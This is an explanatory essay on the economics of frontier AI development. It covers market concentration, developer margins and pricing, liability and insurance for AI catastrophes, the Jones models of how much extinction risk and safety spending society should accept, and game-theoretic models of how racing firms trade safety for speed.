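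Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, studied these forces in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They found fierce competition, but also economies of scale and scope that could concentrate the market. Economies of scale arise because a developer with more customers can spread the cost of training more widely. If training costs $10 million, that is $1 million per customer for a firm with 10 customers and $100,000 for a firm with 100. Economies of scope arise because one model can do many kinds of work, so a firm that already sells coding tools can enter another market cheaply.

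An earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), also lists network effects, first-mover advantages, and limited access to data, computing power and talent. Korinek and Vipra consider the danger of the market "tipping", meaning that a leading firm's advantages would reinforce each other until rivals could no longer compete. They also examine vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, such as the computing power and the model that runs on it.

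The market had not tipped toward a dominant firm by October 2024, when at least 14 companies had frontier models, according to *Neural Network Effects*, a summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Another summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, cites evidence that firms were pricing close to cost and that a new entrant had reached the top within 17 months. This quick entry suggests that barriers were low at the time. They may rise as training becomes more expensive, but a few strong competitors can be enough to keep prices low. Two firms with identical systems and plenty of spare capacity could still compete away each other's profit.

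### Who profits if developers do not

If developers sell at cost, most of the value goes to their customers and, as those customers compete with each other, to the public through lower prices. The owners of scarce inputs take some of it first. AGI would raise demand for chips, electricity and suitable land, and the owners of these inputs could charge more until supply caught up. Land and mineral rights might stay scarce for much longer than chips.

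Graylin thinks companies using AI will be the main winners at first. A 2026 Stanford report that Graylin co-wrote studied 51 successful business deployments and attributed the differences in results to the organisation, never to the AI model. The median productivity gain was 71% in companies where AI agents worked independently and referred only difficult cases to people, compared with 30% where people had to approve the work. Such gains are worth much more than most software bills. Because the study included only successful cases, it can't show what a typical company would gain.

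Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the ability to check AI's work to become a scarce input. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. AI can then do more work than people can afford to check. As the price of doing a task approaches the cost of computing, profits move to firms that own reliable data for checking results, can prove where information came from, or will accept liability if something goes wrong.

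Suppose an AI system prepares a company's accounts for $1, with a 10% chance of an error that would cost the company $300. An expert who could reduce that chance to 1% would cut the expected loss from $30 to $3, so the company might pay up to $27 for the check and only $1 for the accounts. An insurer that could judge the risk accurately might earn a similar amount by covering the loss.

Developers might do the checking themselves. They know their systems well and could offer a guarantee with each one, which would let them keep more of the value. But a guarantee's worth depends on the company that gives it, and customers might prefer an independent checker.

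Catalini and colleagues explain early adoption in the same way. Chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a person can check their output in seconds. Their theory is less convincing where machines can do the checking, as with software that must pass automated tests. Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because both systems may share blind spots.

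The model also predicts that companies will often skip the check, because using unchecked AI can be profitable if other people bear most of the damage when it fails. In that case, the expert in the accounting example would find few buyers, and profits from checking would depend on laws that made companies pay for the harm they caused.

### Margins and prices in 2025 and 2026

Developers still charge more than it costs to run their models. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, Kahn reported. Palazzolo presents the resulting margin of about 85% as a challenge to the company's doubters in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If customers saw rival models as identical and every seller had spare capacity, the margin would be close to zero.

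Most of that margin pays for research and other costs. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months. The company's preferred profit measure, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations, rose from −13% of revenue in the first quarter to 19% in the second, then fell to 15% in the third. Share-based pay reduces shareholders' portion of the company, so the adjusted figures overstate how profitable the business is for them.

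Revenue is also an imperfect base for these percentages. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for customers. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic records those sales gross, so its revenue includes the marketplaces' cut.

Suppliers receive a large part of what customers pay. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, while staff cost about 10%. This fits the prediction that suppliers of scarce inputs take the profit, but part of the increase may be temporary. About half of the third quarter's computing came from expensive short-term deals, which Anthropic plans to replace with cheaper long-term capacity. Much of the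 rest goes on research, an investment the company has chosen to make.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show that it depended even more on a supplier. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, and paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft. It therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers.

According to Graylin, the price per token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) for a fixed level of ability is falling more than tenfold per year. Part of this fall comes from lower running costs, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the developer's margin. But the developer of a model that was the best in the world a year ago can now charge only a small fraction of its original price.

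Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro at $0.87 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25, roughly 34 and 29 times as much. Graylin cites a Stanford index that put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7%. He compares frontier models to supercars in a world that mostly runs on buses and mopeds. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, six of the ten most used models at the end of May were Chinese open-weight models.

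These figures probably overstate how interchangeable the models are. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, and its rankings leave out the many companies that buy directly from a developer. A small difference in quality can also justify a large difference in price, though a developer can charge this premium only while it stays ahead. A job that uses a million tokens of output would cost $25 with Claude and 87 cents with DeepSeek, but if the better model saved an engineer half an hour, it would probably be worth the extra $24.

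Anthropic has started to cut its prices. Nolan reported that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

The leading model also changes often. Graylin says that the top model among users of Cursor, a popular coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, and concludes that customers have no loyalty. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to weaker models at Anthropic and an impressive one from OpenAI. But Anthropic still added more than $5 billion in revenue that quarter, so most of its customers evidently stayed, even if they were quick to try a rival.

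## Who bears the loss in a catastrophe

In the running example, a catastrophe costs society 10,000, while the shareholder loses only the 10 they invested. Who bears the rest depends on whether courts and companies still exist afterwards. After a survivable disaster, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks, victims can sue, insurers can pay and a government can help the injured. An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently destroys civilisation, so nobody is left to enforce a claim.

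### Survivable disasters

A company that causes harm pays damages out of its own assets. If those run out, limited liability normally prevents victims from collecting the rest from its shareholders. The rule lets people buy shares without risking their homes, and large companies would struggle to raise money without it. But it also leaves victims to bear any losses beyond the company's assets, or taxpayers if the government steps in.

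Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Suppose a firm worth 50 has a 10% chance of causing damage of 500. The expected harm is 50, but the firm's expected loss is only 5, because it can lose at most 50.

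The firm may therefore go ahead with a project it should abandon. Any project that earns it more than 5 looks worthwhile to the firm, even if the total benefit to society is far below 50. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

The firm may also take too little care. If extra testing costs 3 and halves the chance of an accident, it prevents expected harm of 25 but saves the firm only 2.5, so the firm skips the tests.

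These figures apply under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing. If a court would accept the extra testing as proper care, the firm can avoid an expected loss of 5 by spending 3 on the tests, so it runs them. Shavell finds that negligence rules can therefore make firms careful even when they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. But a careful firm pays nothing towards the expected harm of 25 that remains, so it has less reason to abandon the project. A court would also have to decide what counts as proper care for a technology with few settled safety standards.

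Shavell treats a firm's assets as a fixed amount, but much of an AI developer's value is expected future profit. Suppose the firm worth 50 has 15 in cash and equipment, and the other 35 is expected profit from customers who would leave after a disaster. Shareholders would still lose 50, but victims could collect at most 15. Victims might get even less if the firm had borrowed against its equipment, because those lenders usually have the first claim on it. The threat of a lawsuit also adds only 15 to the 35 that shareholders would lose anyway when customers left.

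A firm close to bankruptcy has the least to lose. If the same firm were worth only 5, its expected loss from the accident would be 0.5, and a risky product launch might be its best chance of survival.

### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims more than the firm owns, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover in the example would cost at least 50, the firm's entire value, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no cover. A risk-averse firm may buy some, but only if it has enough assets to protect.

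Insurance also has mixed effects on safety. An insurer that can check a firm's precautions will reward care with lower premiums. If the insurer can't check, a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. This complicates proposals for compulsory insurance, a possible remedy that Shavell (2005) studied in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

Developers may not be able to buy enough insurance. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that insurers, even collectively, might lack the expertise and capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient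 coverage".

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so Anthropic's warning is weak evidence that a disaster is likely. It is better evidence about who would pay for one, because Anthropic knows what its own insurance covers.

Losses much smaller than those of a catastrophe have already exceeded the available insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurers did not pay the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Sellers also reports that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Those parties can still recover only as much as the company is able to pay.

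Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the matter put the amount much lower. The cover was at most a fifth of the size of Anthropic's copyright settlement. OpenAI had also considered a "captive", an insurance company that it would own and fund with investors' money. A captive would reserve some money for claims, but it would not increase the total funds of OpenAI and its investors.

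Insurers are also reducing their exposure to businesses that use AI. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Insurers are probably cautious partly because many AI failures could happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a claim for 100. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay about 1,000 a year and will almost never pay more than about 2,000. If all the customers rely on one AI model that would fail for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing 100,000. The expected payout is the same, but the insurer would need fifty times as much in reserve.

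### Sharing the danger of extinction

In an existential catastrophe, a shareholder's financial loss is limited to the amount invested. But founders, employees and investors would also lose their lives and families. So would billions of people with no stake in the company, and future generations would never exist.

Developers who would die with everyone else have a reason to be careful. But in the running example, the founder counts only a personal loss of 100 and leaves out the other 9,900 that society would lose.

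If the chance of success stays at 40%, the founder expects to gain from the attempt as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while society expects to gain only if it is below 3.9%. At a 7% chance of catastrophe, the founder's expected payoff is +3 and society's is −310. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 1 to the founder and 100 to society.

The founder takes too much risk because they would receive 5% of the gains but bear only 1% of the loss. If the founder bore 5% of the loss, or 500, they would accept at most a 2% chance of catastrophe. That limit is stricter than society's because the founder also pays the whole cost of the attempt. In reality, a founder's own death would be about one eight-billionth of the deaths in an extinction, while a successful founder could collect a noticeable fraction of the profits.

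An investor with $1,000 in an AI company's shares would lose far more from extinction than the shares are ever likely to pay. But selling the shares wouldn't make the investor safer, because somebody else would buy them and the attempt would continue. The decision affects only the investor's profit, so keeping the shares makes financial sense. An engineer who is one of thousands may reason the same way about quitting.

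The same logic can apply to whole companies when they have rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

People who run AI companies may care about others, and even a little concern matters when the loss is so large. If the founder gives everyone else's gains and losses 1% of the weight of the founder's own, the founder's expected payoff falls from 0 to −6.1. But if the same founder believes the chance of catastrophe is 3% rather than 10%, the expected payoff rises to about +8. Society's expected payoff is +90 if the founder is right and −610 if the chance is really 10%. Optimists are probably more likely than pessimists to start an AI company.

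Company law can also give directors a duty to consider outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. This structure allows the board to put safety ahead of profit, but the duty does not specify how much weight each interest should receive.

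Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. People would learn more about the risks they face, but the statement would not make the company pay for any harm.

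### How much risk society should accept

Someone who counted everybody's losses might still accept some risk of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) calculates how much, using a hypothetical planner who cares about everyone equally and must decide how long to run a powerful AI.

In the first version of the model, each year of running the AI raises consumption per person at a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e<sup>gT</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−δT</sup>. The planner should continue as long as

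δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life from running the AI a little longer, and the right side is the extra consumption.

American policymakers typically value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year, or about six times average consumption. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner runs the AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never turns it on. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up".

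v rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money. With a 1% annual risk, the planner stops when v reaches 10. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with γ. A higher γ means extra consumption loses its value more quickly.

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, and accepts a total extinction risk of one in three. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. When γ is 3, the planner accepts a risk of only 2%.

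When γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers and γ at 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Well-being is now 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. If the only alternative were to stay at today's level forever, unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction (about 14%).

In a second version of the model, the planner takes the risk all at once, and the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. Since ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the gain anyway, the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 14% to 7%. Jones also considers AI that cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The planner would accept up to these risks:

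| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives matter much more than wealth, because extra money is worth less to people as they become richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. A person who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death if AI would otherwise double their remaining life.

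In the running example, AGI that a firm deploys has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction and γ is 2, that risk is too high in Jones's model to accept for wealth alone, even unlimited wealth. The risk becomes acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

A planner who cares more about the future may accept more or less risk, depending on whether AI extends life. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend life. If it does, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too.

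These high limits assume that people will never get the longer lives unless they take the gamble now. If safer AI could provide the same medicine later, the planner would have to decide how long to wait. Halving the death rate would save about 0.5% of the population each year. Counting only people already alive, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered.

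The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people, who would gain more from higher consumption. This is some reason to expect wealthy founders to be cautious. But the model leaves out fame and power, which could still tempt someone who has all the money they need.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If society develops AI anyway, it must decide how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though Jones notes that this was not necessarily the right amount.

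If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American's share of annual GDP. But the amount worth spending also depends on how well the spending works. At the best level,

share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and the value of life is in years of consumption. Jones starts with cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life. Together these give 1.8%, so society should spend almost 2% of GDP.

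The full model takes account of the way spending becomes less effective as the easiest risks disappear. The remaining risk is

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)<sup>Y</sup>]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that money could eliminate, and Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate.

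In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one-half, γ is 2, and society has ten years before it faces the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $13,400 per American. Over the decade this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
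|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

The main case counts only people alive today, so even a selfish population should spend heavily. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the main parameters. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs.

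But in a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing. In the main case, the first dollar spent buys roughly $3 worth of safety. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth, so society should not spend it.

ξ is the least certain part of the calculation because there is little evidence of how much extinction risk a given sum could eliminate. Spending might also achieve less than the model assumes if there were too few qualified researchers to fund. Jones's results are therefore stronger evidence that safety is valuable than that any particular budget could achieve it.

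Jones's figures also show that a company would count very little of the risk even if it considered the life of every employee. If a developer has 5,000 employees and each would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, eliminating that risk is worth $500 million to them. If the world's eight billion people would pay an average of only $10,000 each, eliminating it is worth $80 trillion to everyone, 160,000 times as much. Jones writes that the actions of AI laboratories have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no part in the decision.

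### Objections to pricing extinction

The $10 million figure is a "value of a statistical life", which economists usually derive from choices about small risks. If workers accept an extra $1,000 for a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied value is $10 million. But few of those workers would agree to certain death for $10 million. The figure is more plausible for a 1% risk than for the risks of 30% or more in Jones's first paper, although the model's treatment of risk aversion partly corrects for this.

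The figure also depends on income. Poor people can afford to pay less for safety, so their lives would count for less than rich people's in a calculation based on willingness to pay. Using the same value for everyone would avoid this, but the result would no longer reflect what people would pay.

Another objection is that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. In the second case, however, the survivors can rebuild, have children and remember the dead. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk.

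People also can't withhold consent to a risk to the whole world, whereas a worker can refuse a dangerous job or ask for higher pay. Victims of extinction can't receive compensation afterwards, so a developer would have to pay them before taking the risk. At the illustrative $10,000 per person, compensating everyone for a 1% chance of death would cost the same $80 trillion.

A defender of Jones's method could reply that society puts an implicit price on extinction whenever it decides how much to spend on safety, and that making the price explicit at least lets people challenge it. Giving extra weight to extinction, or counting future people's lives, would usually strengthen the case for spending more on safety. The same objections are more damaging to the conclusion that longer lives could justify a 25% or 30% chance of extinction, because it assumes that people alive today may gamble humanity's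 survival for their own benefit.

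## How competition trades safety for speed

A founder who fears a catastrophe has a personal reason to be careful, but competition can weaken that reason. While chips and engineers are busy testing one model, they can't train the next, and a month of testing gives rivals a month to catch up. Most formal models of AI races therefore assume that every developer chooses between spending on speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

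These models assume that careless development is quicker, as does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which describes building AGI "without regard for its safety" as faster and easier than building it safely. In Tan's model, a firm instead chooses when to deploy AGI, which becomes safer the longer the firm waits.

### Capability minus caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

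A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team that has a capability of 0.6, chooses a safety level of 0.2 and scores 0.4. The weaker team's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require dislike. If losing the race would make a company worthless, its shareholders get nothing from either a rival's success or a disaster, so their e is 1. If the company could still collect 10% of the winner's payoff as a follower, their e would be 0.9.

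Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so the larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking.

Suppose two teams know nothing about either team's capability, including their own, and both choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains ε × se/µ. But its own AI is now more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the cost is ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

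s = µ / (2e)

This is the equilibrium safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

When µ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster and each team expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team lowered its level to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise to about 60%, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.238. Raising its level to 0.6 would reduce its expected payoff to 0.243. If both teams chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5, but either could then raise its own expected payoff to 0.54 by lowering its level to 0.8.

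With n teams, the safety level is µ/(ne). When µ = e, this is 0.33 for three teams and 0.2 for five. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own AI more dangerous.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a team loses only the prize in a disaster. If each team suffered a further loss as large as the prize, the same calculation would double the safety level, and the two teams above would choose complete safety. The model therefore fits a shareholder with limited liability better than a founder who expects to die in the disaster.

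### What rivals know about each other

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk if it is weak, because otherwise it has little chance of winning. With two teams and e equal to 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e is 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 and still win. To beat it, the second team would have to choose a safety level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

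The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

The no-information condition is the safest in every row, because a team that can't tell whether it is far behind or level with a rival never becomes desperate.

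Depending on µ and e, it can be more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities or to know only their own. When two teams know only their own, a disaster is likely only if both are weak. When they also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. As µ rises, both teams are less likely to be weak, but close races remain fairly common.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, with one exception. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

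The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, adapted it to two states and gave the state with the lower score some chance of winning. Their parameter m, which they call "decisiveness", sets how much a lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, and 73% when m is 10.

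More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness (m) also affects whether the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. When m is high and the rivals are hostile, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. At lower values of m, it makes the race safer, because rivals who discover a wide gap compete less and rivals who discover a narrow one gain little from a small advantage. In one illustration by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the effect switches from safer to more dangerous at an m of 6, when a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

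The race for the atomic bomb may have become more decisive as physicists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident of success. The United States later went ahead with its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. But the war could explain the growing secrecy and haste just as well, so this history is only weak evidence that greater knowledge changed the race.

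In all these models, each side chooses its safety level once. Openness has another benefit if rivals can see and respond to each other's decisions over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by a certain point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they would learn of it too slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

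Trust matters too, since a firm may suspect its rival would never stop. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Detection helps again once it is fast enough.

In experiments, people also respond to a rival's behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 participants in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

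The researchers expected players facing a 90% maximum to be more careful than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. This supports the idea that fear of losing drives risk-taking. But the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people treat a danger they share with everyone.

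### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues describe a race in which safety slows development but uses no money or computing power. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the researchers call "doom" but delays AGI.

In the paper's analysis, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms leaves each firm with fewer resources, but each puts a larger share of them into speed. Total spending on speed rises and total spending on safety falls, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

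They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm's expected payoff from AGI goes from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda, one of the three, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

A simplified example can reproduce these results. Its rules and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. A firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the spending on speed. If the winner spent 15% of its resources on speed, its AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The prize is 50, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100, like the founder's loss in the running example. AGI would take two years on average if the whole pool went on speed, and firms discount the future at 5% a year. In equilibrium:

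| Firms (illustrative) | Share spent on speed (also the risk of catastrophe) | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 18.5 years | +33.8 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 12.9 years | +5.6 | 15.1% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 11.5 years | −3.7 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 10.5 years | −11.0 | 19.8% |
| 10 | 20.3% | 9.8 years | −16.3 | 21.4% |

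With two firms, each has an even chance of winning, so each firm's expected prize is 25 × 84.5%, or 21.1, and its expected loss from catastrophe is 15.5. With three firms, the expected prize falls to 13.8 and the expected loss rises to 17.4. The critical number therefore lies between two and three.

More resources bring AGI sooner however many firms there are, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find this. In the example, it happens because firms care about how long they wait. With two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so impatience is one of their reasons for spending on speed. More resources shorten the wait anyway, so the firms can put a larger share into safety. With five firms, each expects to lose from AGI, so each holds back a little on speed to postpone it. More resources bring AGI closer whatever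 one firm does, so holding back achieves less and the firms spend a larger share on speed.

A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in one with very few firms. In the example, though, doubling every firm's resources changes the risk by only about one percentage point or less, unless there is only one firm. Going from one firm to two raises the risk by nearly five points.

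### Whether more firms always mean more risk

New AI firms often bring new money and chips instead of taking them from a fixed pool. In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own computing power as others join. When there are two labs, they use 11% of their computing power for research that makes AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, those figures rise to 50% and 75%. With four, the labs use 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%.

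These figures assume that an industry doing a given share of research is equally dangerous however many labs it has, so the increase comes entirely from how labs behave. Gan also tries a version in which each new lab adds danger of its own. The pressure on each lab to race then peaks at three labs, but total risk keeps rising up to five, the largest number tested.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion a year before he co-wrote the paper on fixed resources. In this model, every firm deploys a system, and the least restricted one determines the risk for everyone. A firm that is more careful than its rivals becomes less competitive without making anyone safer, so all the firms end up equally reckless. A single developer would be safer, but two competitors can be more dangerous than three or more. With more competitors, a slightly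 stronger system is less likely to decide who wins, so a firm gains less by loosening its restrictions.

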